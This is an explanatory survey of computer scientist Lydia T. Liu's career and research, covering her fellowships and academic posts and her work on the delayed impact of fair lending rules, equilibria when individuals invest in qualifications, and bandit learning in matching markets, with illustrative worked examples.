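# Lydia T. Liu's career and research, from Berkeley PhD to Princeton professor

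## Education, fellowship and academic posts

Lydia T. Liu is an assistant professor of computer science at Princeton University. She works on algorithms that predict outcomes for individual people, such as how likely a student is to graduate or a borrower is to repay a loan, and studies what happens to those people after a university, bank or court acts on the prediction. Computer scientists can measure whether such predictions are accurate and whether they treat groups alike, but most of her work concerns the separate question of whether people end up better off.

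Suppose a university has software that gives a first-year student a 60% chance of graduating. That estimate is a *prediction*. The university also has a policy that an adviser will call every student whose chance is below 70%. This policy is a *decision rule* because it turns a number into an action. The call, along with any help the adviser offers, is an *intervention*, an action meant to change the student's outcome. Even if the prediction is accurate, the call may not help her. The students with the lowest chances are also not necessarily the ones a call would help most, so an accurate prediction and a sensible-looking rule can together send advisers to the wrong students.

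In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Liu, Raji and colleagues describe real systems that failed at different points along this chain. One is the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Its predictions were poor in tests outside the setting where its makers developed it. It missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. In another example, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment program for each jobseeker. The tool was designed to identify what would help a person, not only who was at risk, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

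The working paper grew out of a five-day workshop in Banff, Canada, and has about 35 authors from computer science, statistics, law and the social sciences. They want researchers to treat the introduction of a predictive model in an office as a policy change, and to judge it by what happens to people afterwards. They want the results compared with what the office would otherwise have done, which is seldom nothing. A housing agency without an algorithm, for example, still ranks applicants by categories of need or local ties. They also concede that an organization may sometimes do better by getting more resources than by rationing its existing ones more cleverly. The paper sets out a research program rather than a finding, but it is the fullest statement of Liu's interests as of 2025, which were quite different from those she started with.

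### Princeton and Berkeley

Liu earned a bachelor's degree at Princeton in operations research and financial engineering, a branch of applied mathematics concerned with planning, allocation and risk. Her early papers had little to do with social questions. Her publication list includes a 2016 workshop paper, set in the video game Minecraft, on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. It also includes two statistics papers with Amit Singer, a Princeton mathematician, on principal component analysis, a standard method for reducing many measurements to the few directions in which they vary most. The first, published in 2018 and also with Edgar Dobriban, extended the method to a wider family of probability distributions, including those for counts. The second, published in 2020 and also with Zhizhen Zhao, adapted it to images that may appear at any rotation. By then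 she was publishing on quite different topics.

She completed her doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022. Her publications divide fairly neatly between her two advisers. She and one of them, Moritz Hardt, who is known for work on fairness in machine learning, wrote about how the decision rules of lenders and other institutions affect the groups of people they are applied to. Their first paper together, on the delayed impact of fair lending rules, won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2018. Sarah Dean, Esther Rolf and Max Simchowitz were co-authors, and the same group, with others, later studied how an institution might weigh people's welfare against its other objectives when its data are noisy. An early version of that work won a best paper award at a 2019 workshop on AI for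 social good.

She and Michael I. Jordan, who works across statistics and machine learning, wrote about optimization and later about matching markets, where participants such as workers and employers learn whom they prefer through repeated matches. A third line of work, on people who change their behavior in response to an algorithm, came from outside Berkeley. She wrote two papers on it with Christian Borgs, the first also with Jennifer Chayes, Adam Tauman Kalai, Nika Haghtalab and Ashia Wilson, and the second also with Nikhil Garg.

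Schwarz (2024) interviewed Liu for Princeton's computer science department in *Lydia Liu, an expert on the social impacts of machine learning*. Liu said that the social uses of engineering had always interested her, but that she began graduate school with purely mathematical work on algorithm design. She kept returning to the question of what machine learning was for. If researchers make the algorithm better, she asked herself, "who is that going to help?"

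The dates of her papers suggest that her work on the social effects of algorithms overlapped with her more mathematical work rather than replacing it. In 2018, the year of the prize-winning lending paper, she also published a paper with Jordan and others on a mathematical problem. A learning algorithm can only reduce its error on a sample of data, while its designers care about error in the whole population, and the paper examined how the low points of the two error surfaces relate. The matching-market papers of 2020 and 2021 are also about algorithm design, though by then she was designing for a good result for the market as a whole.

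Her dissertation, *Social Dynamics of Machine Learning for Decision Making*, covers both advisers' areas of research. One half deals with the long-term fairness of algorithmic decisions and the other with long-term stability in matching markets. Liu calls the second topic "adjacent" to the first, which seems about right, since both involve effects that an algorithm's designer would miss by looking at one decision at a time. A lending rule that looks fair when it is applied may leave a disadvantaged group worse off later. In a matching market, one participant's attempt to learn its own preferences may interfere with everyone else's. The two halves differ in their mathematics and in who is at risk.

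While at Berkeley, Liu also worked with education researchers to study whether machine learning could help with admissions, dropout and large online courses. This interest led to a 2023 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with Serena Wang, Tolani Britton and Rediet Abebe. Education has since become the field where she most often tests her ideas against practice.

### The 2019 Open Philanthropy fellowship

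In May 2019, midway through the doctorate, Liu became one of eight students in that year's class of the Open Phil AI Fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that has since changed its name. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, it chose the eight from more than 175 applicants and set aside about $2,325,000 for the group over five years, an average of about $290,000 each. The total was an estimate because tuition and exchange rates could change, and the grant notice does not list individual amounts.

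Open Philanthropy funded the fellowship through its program on potential risks from advanced AI. It thought that progress in AI might eventually change civilization as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had, and it expected the change to be good on the whole but saw significant risks. It said it had chosen students who had excelled academically, knew the technical material and reasoned carefully, and who wanted to focus their research on how AI could affect the world at large over the long run. It gave them what it called "a broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable and then act on their own judgment.

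In the same notice, Liu wrote that she aimed to establish theoretical foundations for algorithms that perform reliably and have "positive long-term societal impact", and to understand their "distributional effects", meaning who gains and who loses, in settings that change over time. Open Philanthropy also wrote "long-term", but it was referring to the future course of civilization, while Liu's papers of the time dealt with something closer to the interval between a loan and the borrower's next credit score. Effects on civilization might be built out of many such shorter-term effects, but neither description includes that argument.

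Her classmates' topics were just as varied, so we can't infer much about a fellow's beliefs from their place in the class. Smitha Milli, another of Hardt's students, wanted machine learning systems that were more "value-aligned". Aidan Gomez was working on scaling neural networks towards trillions of parameters. Julius Adebayo's interests included privacy and bias, and Liu's co-author Simchowitz studied learning problems that unfold over time.

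The grant does not show what Liu thinks about AI as a catastrophic risk. Her Princeton profile, dissertation abstract and 2024 interview contain no statement on the subject. A doctoral student can accept a funder's money without agreeing with its forecasts, and this funder did not ask for agreement.

On November 18, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It said it would keep the same mission and planned to advise more donors besides its founding partner, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It now writes about AI with, if anything, more urgency, describing possible "unprecedented risks" and a narrow window for technical and policy safeguards.

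Besides the fellowship, Liu's Princeton departmental profile also lists a Microsoft Ada Lovelace Fellowship, an NUS Development Grant and the ICML prize. Her homepage adds an Amazon Research Award.

### Cornell and the return to Princeton

From 2022 to 2023 Liu was a postdoctoral associate in computer science at Cornell University, in the Artificial Intelligence, Policy, and Practice initiative. She worked with Jon Kleinberg, a theorist of algorithms and networks, Karen Levy, a sociologist who writes on law and technology, and Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics of machine learning. The four wrote a paper on when predicting someone's outcome helps a person trying to improve it. This was a change of topic for Liu, and her collaborators were different too. At Berkeley she had worked mostly with people who prove theorems about learning algorithms, whereas Levy and Barocas studied those algorithms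 from the perspective of institutions and policy.

During this period she gave a special seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the abstract, which MIT CSAIL published as *Towards Responsible Machine Learning in Societal Systems*, she spoke of aligning machine learning systems with the societal values of "equity and long-term welfare". In AI safety, "alignment" usually refers to a different problem, that of getting a powerful system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Liu's examples were lending, hiring and markets. A lending system may do exactly what the lender intended and still fail to serve those societal values, if the lender's objective conflicts with them.

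She joined the Princeton faculty in January 2024. In a conversation with Schwarz that July, she said that so much attention goes to the accuracy of predictions that what to do with the information "sometimes becomes an afterthought". She also said that the human effort put into using a prediction matters as much as the quality of the tool, and that when students do become more successful, the algorithm is never the whole reason. The interview includes no figures to support these claims. At the time, Liu was evaluating the effects of data-driven advising on students. She later examined advisers' own judgment with Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025).

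Liu's teaching addresses the same questions. In her fall 2024 graduate course, *AI, Society, and Education* (Liu, 2024), six of the twelve weekly meetings covered what she calls evaluation science: how to find out whether a tool works, for whom, and whether the result carries over to another school. One week's reading was a field experiment on reminding students to renew their financial aid. It compared choosing students by predicted risk with choosing them by how much a reminder was likely to change what they did, and so provided data on the problem raised by the adviser's phone call. Guest speakers came from universities, Khan Academy and the Duolingo English Test. The department also scheduled her to teach its introductory machine learning course in spring 2025.

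Some of her newer papers are about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Princeton University's list of her 2025 publications includes one on the quality of these models' answers in different languages and another that applies item response theory to mathematics benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, as separate quantities, so that a score depends on which questions someone got right and not just on how many. Liu had taught it in the seventh week of the graduate course. The list also includes a paper with Inioluwa Deborah Raji on how to evaluate interventions based on predictions when a person makes the final decision.

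Liu directs Princeton's HAIKU Lab, which studies how people and AI systems work together on consequential decisions. Its methods are computational modeling, statistical evaluation and what Princeton University's *AI Support for the Humanities @ Princeton* calls sociotechnical analysis, the study of a tool together with the people and institutions around it. The lab's listed current work is on long-range dependencies in sequences, or how well AI systems keep track of an early event that matters much later. One application is modeling the course of people's lives, where a missed year of school might affect earnings decades later. The other is the structure of fictional narrative, where a letter in the second chapter may determine the ending. Social scientists and humanists collaborate on both. The life-course work continues her research on predicting what will happen to individuals, but the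 work on fiction is a departure because it doesn't involve decisions that could harm people.

She is also an associated faculty member of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and her homepage lists other affiliations, including the AI Lab, the Center for Statistics and Machine Learning and the research initiative Princeton Language and Intelligence. The university has since placed these three in a new academic unit, Data and Intelligent Systems, which it announced in September 2026 (*Princeton strengthens its support for AI and data science scholarship*, 2026). The psychologist and computer scientist Tom Griffiths and the political scientist Arthur Spirling lead the unit. Its two branches are the AI Lab, which includes Princeton Language and Intelligence, and the Center for Statistics and Machine Learning. The unit planned to open two more initiatives that fall, one on AI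 alignment and safety under the computer scientist Elad Hazan, and one on AI and society under the sociologist Janet Vertesi and the historian Matt Jones.

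## Models of what lending decisions do to borrowers

A bank that lends to everyone above a single credit-score cutoff will usually approve a smaller share of a disadvantaged group. One remedy is to make the bank's decision rule meet a *fairness criterion*, a statistical condition such as equal approval rates for both groups. By 2018 computer scientists had proposed several such criteria to protect disadvantaged groups, but had seldom proved that the criteria do so. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out when two of the best-known criteria help a disadvantaged group and when they hurt it.

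This prize-winning paper grew out of a presentation to a fall 2017 Berkeley class on fairness in machine learning. It is about *delayed impact*, the change in a group's welfare after the results of decisions are known. Liu's example in her dissertation, *Social Dynamics of Machine Learning for Decision Making*, is the change in average credit scores after a bank starts using a new algorithm to approve loans.

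### The model and its three decision rules

The model has one bank and two groups of applicants, A and B, of which A is disadvantaged. Each applicant has a score x and repays a loan with probability ρ(x). Applicants with the same score are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to.

The bank's expected profit on a loan is u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x)), where ρ(x) is the probability that a borrower with score x repays, u₊ is what the bank earns on a repaid loan, and u₋, a negative number, is what it loses on a default. The borrower's expected change in score has the same form, Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)), where c₊ is the points a borrower gains by repaying and c₋, also negative, is the penalty for defaulting. Rejected applicants keep their scores. The group's mean change in score, Δμ, is the sum over all scores of the share of the group at that score, times the chance of approval,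 times Δ(x). If Δμ is below zero, Liu and her coauthors say the decision rule causes "active harm".

They compare three rules. Under *unconstrained profit*, the bank makes every loan it expects to profit from. Under *demographic parity*, it must approve the same share of both groups. Under *equal opportunity*, it must approve the same share of those who would repay in both groups. Under the last two rules, the bank still maximizes its profit within that constraint. Both generally require a different cutoff for each group, which the authors acknowledge could face legal challenges.

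A lending rule's effect on group A depends on the share of its members the bank approves. The *outcome curve* plots the change in A's mean score against A's approval rate. The bank approves people from the highest score downward, so the first loans go to those most likely to repay and the curve rises. It peaks at the best rate for the group, where the next borrower's score would not change on average. Each further loan lowers the mean, until the losses cancel all the earlier gains at an approval rate called the harm threshold.

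The profit-maximizing rate lies at or before the peak if every loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. Liu and colleagues assume this because a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when a borrower repays, so it has reason to be more cautious than the borrower. Under this assumption, unconstrained lending never causes active harm in their model. A lender that profits from loans that harm its customers, for example through high fees, would violate the assumption. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, call such customers "extractive candidates" and need the same assumption to rule them out.

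### A worked example

The groups in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and a default subtracts 150. If ρ is the probability of repayment, borrowers gain on average when 75ρ is greater than 150(1 − ρ), or when ρ is above 2/3. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment, so it needs ρ above 0.8 to profit on average.

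In group A, which makes up 18% of the population, 20% of members repay with probability 0.85, 20% with probability 0.7, and 60% with probability 0.4. In group B, 60% repay with probability 0.95 and 40% with probability 0.4.

| Decision rule | Share of A approved | Share of B approved | Change in A's mean score | Bank's profit (unconstrained = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained profit | 20% | 60% | +8.25 | 100 |
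| Equal opportunity | 40% | 43% | +9.75 | 68 |
| Demographic parity | 60% | 60% | −2.25 | 76 |

In group A, a bank with no fairness constraint lends only to the best risks. They gain 41.25 points each on average, which raises the whole group's mean by 8.25. Equal opportunity extends loans to the borrowers at 0.7, who gain 7.5 points each although the bank loses money on them. It also makes the bank cut its lending to B. Under parity, the bank prefers to keep all its profitable loans to B, so it must also approve 60% of A, including a third of the people at 0.4. Those borrowers lose 60 points each on average. The best approval rate for group A is 40%, and the harm threshold is 56.25%.

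These results are sensitive to the size of the groups. If A made up 17% of the population instead of 18%, equal opportunity would lower A's mean score by about 8 points, because the bank would earn more by keeping all its good loans to B and approving about 70% of A. If A made up 30%, parity would lead the bank to approve 40% of both groups, and A's mean score would rise by 9.75 points.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, either criterion can raise a group's mean score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the score distributions, the group sizes, and the gains and losses for the bank and for borrowers. A small group is at particular risk of receiving too many loans, because the bank loses little on bad loans to a few people compared with what it would lose by giving up good loans to the majority.

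Neither criterion is always better for the disadvantaged group, A. Liu and her coauthors describe a class of cases in which equal opportunity avoids the harm that parity causes, because it gives A fewer loans. But equal opportunity can also result in too little lending to A. If A has some excellent risks and many very poor ones, ordinary lending may already reach a larger share of A's repayers than of B's, so equalizing the two shares would mean fewer loans for A.

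### The credit-score simulation

To see whether harm could occur with realistic score distributions, Liu and her coauthors used 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk credit scores from 2003, taken from a US Federal Reserve dataset. They compared white and Black borrowers, with the Black group at 18% of the population. They estimated repayment probabilities from data on whether each person fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the following 18 to 24 months.

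When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned it, parity lowered the Black group's mean score. Equal opportunity and unconstrained lending had similar effects on that group, and neither caused harm. At a ratio of ten, none of the three rules caused harm. The worked example suggests why a fairness criterion can help more when the bank is more cautious. At a ratio of ten, the bank needs a repayment probability of about 0.91, so without a fairness criterion it would lend to nobody in group A. Parity would make it approve the best 20%, and the group would gain 8.25 points.

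Liu and her coauthors assumed the score changes of 75 and 150 points in this simulation. The dataset shows who fell behind on debts but not how receiving a loan affected anyone's later score. In their 2019 abridgement they call the changes "simulated". The result depends heavily on these figures. If a default in the worked example lowered a borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, parity would raise group A's mean by 13.5 points, more than unconstrained lending would. The simulation therefore shows that parity could cause harm under plausible conditions, but it is not evidence that parity has lowered any real borrower's score.

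In the data, unlike in the model, Black and white borrowers with the same score repaid at different rates, so the authors let ρ differ by group. They note that the difference could arise because the scores mismeasure one group.

Such errors can strengthen the case for a fairness criterion. If a bank systematically underestimates group A's scores, it approves too few of A's members, and a rule that raises A's approval rate is more likely to help. Suppose the bank in the example wrongly estimated that A's best borrowers repay with probability 0.7. Under unconstrained lending, it would approve no one in A, and the group would miss out on its 8.25 points.

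### Optimizing outcomes directly

A bank that wants to help group A could do so directly, without matching A's approval rate to B's. Liu and colleagues propose choosing the rule that raises A's mean score the most while keeping the bank's loss of profit within a set limit. The solution is again a cutoff, which sets A's approval rate at the best level for the group or as close to it as the limit permits. In the worked example, the bank would approve 40% of A and still approve 60% of B. A would gain 9.75 points, the same as under equal opportunity, but the bank would give up about 5% of its profit instead of 32%.

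This proposal requires the bank to know how loans change people's scores. Liu and her coauthors acknowledge this, and add that without a careful model of outcomes, nobody can foresee the effects of a fairness criterion either. An average can also hide individual losses. Of the borrowers who repay with probability 0.7, three in ten default and lose 150 points, even though the group's average score rises. Liu and her coauthors list individual outcomes among the subjects for future work.

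*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) replaces the assumed outcome model with records of outcomes under an earlier decision rule, such as applicants' savings rates two years after a decision. Its algorithm, ELF, gives more weight to records of decisions that the new rule would make more often than the earlier one did. ELF selects a candidate rule using part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the test can't establish with the chosen confidence that the rule meets the welfare target, ELF returns "No Solution Found".

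The guarantee holds only if conditions have not changed since the bank collected the data, a requirement that is hard to meet when the outcome takes years to appear. The method also works only if the earlier rule had some chance of making each decision the new one might make. If a bank has always rejected people with scores below 600, its records contain nothing about the effect of lending to them, and they may be the people a fairness criterion would lead it to approve.

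Banks also never find out whether the people they rejected would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) presents an algorithm for this problem. In a simulated market with ten possible credit scores, the algorithm achieved the same fairness as a method that was given the missing outcomes.

### Rejected applicants and later rounds

In the 2018 model, a rejection has no effect on an applicant's score. Liu and her coauthors argue that a denied credit application does little damage compared with a default, and that the model captures the harm of being denied opportunities as a growing gap between groups. In their worked example, unconstrained lending raises group A's mean score by 8.25 points and group B's by 38.25, so the gap widens by 30 points. This partly answers the objection that the model ignores the harm of rejection, but a bank that rejected everyone in group A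 would still cause no "active harm" by the paper's definition.

They also show how to add a separate effect for rejected applicants. Their results then hold as long as unconstrained lending does not lower the group's mean score, which it could do if rejection lowers applicants' scores enough. If each rejection in the example lowered an applicant's score by more than about 26 points, parity would leave group A better off than unconstrained lending. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, include such a penalty in their version of the model and give the example of patients who get worse when refused treatment.

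The model also covers only one round of decisions. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that the designers of a system usually know when they will next review it, and that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the lending rule. They add that the model could be applied repeatedly, and others soon did this. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) restates the model in terms of cause and effect, extends it to two steps, and includes an experiment in which the credit bureau, rather than the bank, changes its policy by raising low scores. Banks that followed demographic parity responded more strongly than those that followed equal opportunity, making more loans to people with raised scores who were unlikely to repay.

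Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and colleagues simulated many rounds of lending in *Fairness is not static* (2020). Srinivasan (2020) reports in *ML-fairness-gym* that a bank following equal opportunity lent too much to the disadvantaged group and left a wider gap in credit scores than a profit-maximizing bank did. But the group received many more loans. Whether it was worse off depends on whether welfare is measured by credit scores or by access to credit, a choice built into the 2018 model.

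The simulation also showed that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity in every round but still violate it overall. Suppose it approves half of each group's repayers in one year and all of them in the next. If most of A's repayers apply in the first year and most of B's in the second, the bank will have approved a smaller share of A's repayers than of B's over the two years.

Some of the more recent findings on long-run fairness are more encouraging. Jabbari and Wang study a lender that also makes loans that lose money at first but raise borrowers' scores. They call the recipients "investment candidates", and the borrowers at 0.7 in the worked example are examples of them. In a simulation of one million people over 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap between the groups and earned more than the three alternatives, including one that maximized immediate profit. But their proof for the case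 where scores change after every loan assumes that investment candidates almost never default, and borrowers at 0.7 default 30% of the time.

Valdrighi and colleagues study when a fairer lending rule also becomes better for the lender, after the lender's decisions have changed the population of applicants. Accepting an applicant just below the break-even point costs the lender very little now, and if she repays, she returns as a better customer. In their experiments with the Federal Reserve credit data, giving fairness only a small weight was never the best choice when the lender counted just the gains and losses on loans it had made, because some fairer rule did at least as well for both the lender and fairness, and better on one of them. They also found that a lender that measures success by the accuracy of its decisions can benefit when borrowers default and their scores fall, because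 it can then reject them with more confidence.

The applicants may also change from one round to the next. In *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), the lending rule affects people's wealth and who applies later. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates applicants who stop applying after rejections they consider unfair. Without a fairness criterion, the disadvantaged group dropped out faster, which made the lender look fairer than it was. Demographic parity produced the largest long-term disparity of the rules tested. The results are preliminary and come from synthetic data with five rounds.

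Delayed impact is now a standard topic in research on long-term fairness. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a separate problem setting, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) recasts the lending model as a case of performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the population they describe. The later simulations do not independently confirm the 2018 results, because several use the same Federal Reserve data with score changes that their authors chose, and *FairSense* (2025) takes its lending parameters from earlier studies.

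*Simulating Eutopia* justifies relying on simulation by arguing that measuring long-term harm would mean subjecting real borrowers to rules that researchers expect to fail, which would be unethical and conflict with fair-lending regulations. This is a good reason not to run such an experiment, but it would not stop researchers from following borrowers after a bank had changed its cutoff for its own reasons.

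### Calibration and welfare-aware decisions

In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (2019), Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt asked which fairness criterion a learning algorithm tends to meet when none is imposed. They found that it was calibration by group, which means that people with the same score repay at the same rate whichever group they belong to. The 2018 model had assumed this. They proved that, under reasonable conditions, the closer an algorithm's predictions are to the best possible ones, the closer they are to being calibrated. When the groups repay at different rates, such predictions also violate other common criteria, including demographic parity. A lender that cites calibrated scores as proof of fairness may therefore be showing only that its predictions are accurate.

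The other paper, *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020), develops the idea of optimizing outcomes directly. Rolf, Simchowitz, Dean, Liu and colleagues considered an institution that has inexact estimates of profit and welfare for each person. The institution combines the two estimates in a weighted sum and approves everyone above a cutoff. Changing the weights produces the available trade-offs between profit and welfare, and the researchers derived limits on the loss caused by errors in the estimates. They also showed that many rules that maximize profit under a fairness criterion are equivalent to such weighted rules, so choosing a criterion implicitly puts a value on welfare. They tested the approach on online content recommendation and on abalone fishing, where a large catch today can leave fewer abalone for later.

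## Models of people and markets that respond to algorithms

In the delayed-impact model, borrowers repay or default with fixed probabilities and never change their behavior in response to the bank's rule. Liu also wrote four papers in which people do respond, by deciding whether to get a qualification, whom to approach for a match, or how hard to compete for a place. The results are theorems and simulations, not observations of how real applicants or employers reacted to an algorithm.

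### Investing in a qualification

In *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019) study a feedback loop between an institution and its applicants. Each person decides whether to invest in a qualification, such as a degree or job skills. The institution can't see the qualification directly, so its decision rule relies on signs of it, such as test scores and references. The institution then refits the rule to the new population, and the next applicants make their choices in response.

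People decide whether to become qualified based on how the current rule treats their own group. Suppose acceptance is worth w, and the rule accepts a share TPR of the group's qualified members and a share FPR of its unqualified members. Qualifying raises a person's chance of acceptance by TPR − FPR, so she does it if w(TPR − FPR) is greater than the cost C. A rule that makes more mistakes about a group therefore gives its members less reason to qualify.

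The economists Coate and Loury introduced a model of this kind in 1993, using a single score that works the same way for every group. Liu and her coauthors allow many signs of qualification, whose distribution can differ between groups even among equally qualified people. For example, people who write reference letters describe competent men and women in different terms.

If one rule can classify everyone correctly, the loop has only one long-run outcome in which anyone qualifies. In that outcome, which is also the best one, everyone whose cost is below w invests. If each group needs a different rule, using a shared rule can lead to much worse results.

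In an illustrative example, test scores run from 0 to 100. Qualified members of group X score above 50 and unqualified members score below it, while in group Y the dividing line is 80. Scores are spread evenly within each range. The groups are the same size, and the institution gains as much from accepting a qualified person as it loses from accepting an unqualified one. Acceptance is worth $50,000, and the cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly from zero to $100,000, so half of each group would qualify under a perfect rule.

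Suppose the institution starts with a cutoff of 70. Qualified members of X pass only 60% of the time, so qualifying is worth $30,000 to members of X, and 30% of them do it. In Y, all the qualified pass, along with one in eight of the unqualified, and about 44% qualify. The institution saves more by rejecting Y's unqualified members than it loses by rejecting more of X's qualified ones, so it raises the cutoff to 80. X's qualification rate falls to 20% and stays there. If the institution had started at 55, it would have moved to 50, and Y would have lost out.

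| Cutoff | Share of X that qualifies | Share of Y that qualifies | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 31% | Yes |
| About 62 | 38% | 38% | No, a small disturbance sends the cutoff to 50 or 80 |
| 80 | 20% | 50% | Yes |

Liu gives a similar example in *When bias begets bias*, a Microsoft Research post about the project, which began during her internship there. In her example, qualified students in one group score above 1200 on the SAT, and those in the other score above 1500. A university that starts with a cutoff of 1400 ends up raising it to 1500.

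Liu and colleagues also find this pattern when the two groups are mirror images, so that neither is inherently disadvantaged. Here the institution earns more at either lopsided outcome than at the balanced one, so it has no reason to preserve the balance. If it loses more on an unqualified person than it gains on a qualified one, the process never settles. The institution chooses the rule that suits the group with fewer qualified people, that group invests more, and the institution then switches to the other group's rule.

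When the scores of qualified and unqualified people overlap, no rule can separate them perfectly, even within one group, and a single group can have several long-run outcomes. If very few people are qualified, the institution does best by rejecting everyone, so no one has a reason to become qualified.

One possible remedy is a separate rule for each group. In the example, cutoffs of 50 for X and 80 for Y would bring both groups to 50%. Separate rules never lower a group's long-run rate if each group has a perfect rule. Otherwise they can lower it, because a group with few qualified members may get a strict rule that discourages investment when a shared rule would have encouraged it.

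Liu and her coauthors simulated this with the Federal Reserve credit scores from the lending paper. When costs were spread evenly, separate rules raised the qualification rates of the white and Asian groups and lowered those of the Black and Hispanic groups, all by less than three percentage points. The effects were much larger under cost distributions chosen to produce several stable outcomes, so the simulations show that serious harm is possible but not that it is likely.

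The other remedy is to subsidize the qualification. A subsidy makes a better long-run outcome possible for the group that receives it, even without a perfect rule, but the process may not reach that outcome. In the simulations, where the other groups had an average cost of 0.6, lowering the Black group's average cost to 0.35 raised its qualification rate. Below 0.35 the rate fell again, and at 0.30 with separate rules the process cycled. Large subsidies for one group also lowered investment by others. The subsidy has to help people become qualified, for example by paying tuition at a good school. Earlier research had found that subsidizing test preparation, which raises scores without making anyone more qualified, could hurt disadvantaged groups.

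The main assumption is that people choose rationally and can become qualified by making the required investment. However, Liu and her coauthors point out that a capable business owner may still default on a loan after an economic shock. They also assume that the institution knows its error rates exactly, although it never learns how the people it rejected would have done. The 2026 algorithm for selective labels addresses this missing information in a lending model.

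### Learning whom to match with

Liu wrote her two papers on competition in matching markets with Horia Mania and her adviser, Michael I. Jordan, and Feng Ruan joined them for the second. The setting resembles an online labor platform such as Upwork, where an employer with many similar tasks learns which workers are good by hiring them.

A matching of employers to workers is *stable* if no employer and worker would both prefer each other to their current partners. The Gale–Shapley algorithm of 1962 finds one. Each employer offers a job to its favorite worker, each worker holds on to the best offer and rejects the others, and rejected employers try their next choice until the rejections stop. Every employer then has the best partner it could have in any stable matching. The algorithm requires everyone to know their own preferences, but employers on a platform have to learn theirs.

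*Bandit learning* is the study of how to learn by trial which of several options is best, when each trial returns a noisy reward and time spent on a poor option lowers the total reward. *Regret* is the total reward a learner would have received from a benchmark choice minus what it actually received. If regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. A market can have several stable matchings, so an employer's regret can be measured against either its best or its worst stable match.

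*Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019) compares two algorithms for a platform with N employers and K workers, where K is at least N. Workers know their own preferences. The difficulty depends on Δ, the smallest gap in average payoff that employers have to detect.

In *explore-then-commit*, the platform rotates employers through all the workers a fixed number of times, runs Gale–Shapley once on the estimated preferences, and keeps that matching. Regret against the best stable match is at most of order K log T/Δ², but the platform must know Δ in advance to choose the number of trials. With ten employers, ten workers and 10,000 rounds, the paper's formula requires about 140 trials of each worker if Δ is 0.5. If Δ is 0.1, it requires about 2,200 trials of each worker, or 22,000 rounds in total, which exceeds the 10,000 available.

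The second algorithm uses optimistic estimates, known as *upper confidence bounds*. Each employer ranks workers by their average payoff plus a margin, which is large when the employer has tried the worker only a few times. The platform runs Gale–Shapley on these rankings every round. The algorithm doesn't need to know Δ, but its regret bound is weaker. The bound is of order NK log T/Δ² and applies only to regret against the worst stable match. Liu, Mania and Jordan show why with a market of three employers and three workers.

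| Employer | True order of preference | Worker | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2 | B, A, C | B | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | C, A, B | C | 3, 1, 2 |

The best stable matching for the employers gives each its first choice, pairing employer 1 with A, 2 with B and 3 with C. Suppose employer 3 wrongly ranks A above C. It makes an offer to A, who prefers it to employer 1. Employer 1 then makes an offer to B, who drops employer 2 to accept. Employer 2 makes an offer to A, who drops employer 3, and employer 3 ends up with C.

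Employer 3 therefore gets its true favorite and never hires A, so its inflated estimate of A never falls. This repeats every round, leaving employers 1 and 2 with their second choices, and their regret against their best stable match grows in proportion to T. The matching is still stable, and workers A and B now have their first choices, so whether the market has failed depends on whose welfare counts.

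One employer's uncertainty can also hurt another without such a trap. If both workers in a small market prefer employer 1, and employer 1 is nearly indifferent between them, employer 2 has to take whoever is left, even though it may care greatly which worker it gets.

An employer might misreport its rankings to get better matches. Liu and colleagues prove that if all other employers submit their optimistic rankings honestly, an employer that misreports can beat its best stable match by at most a logarithmic amount. They leave open whether it could do much better than its worst stable match.

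### Matching without a platform

Most online marketplaces have no central body that assigns matches. In *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2020) model a market in which employers choose which workers to approach. If several employers approach the same worker, the worker accepts their preferred employer, and the others earn nothing and learn nothing about the worker's quality.

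Their algorithm avoids such conflicts by using what everyone saw in the previous round. An employer rules out any worker who was just hired by an employer that the worker likes better. It then approaches the remaining worker with the highest optimistic estimate. With a fixed probability, it instead repeats its last attempt.

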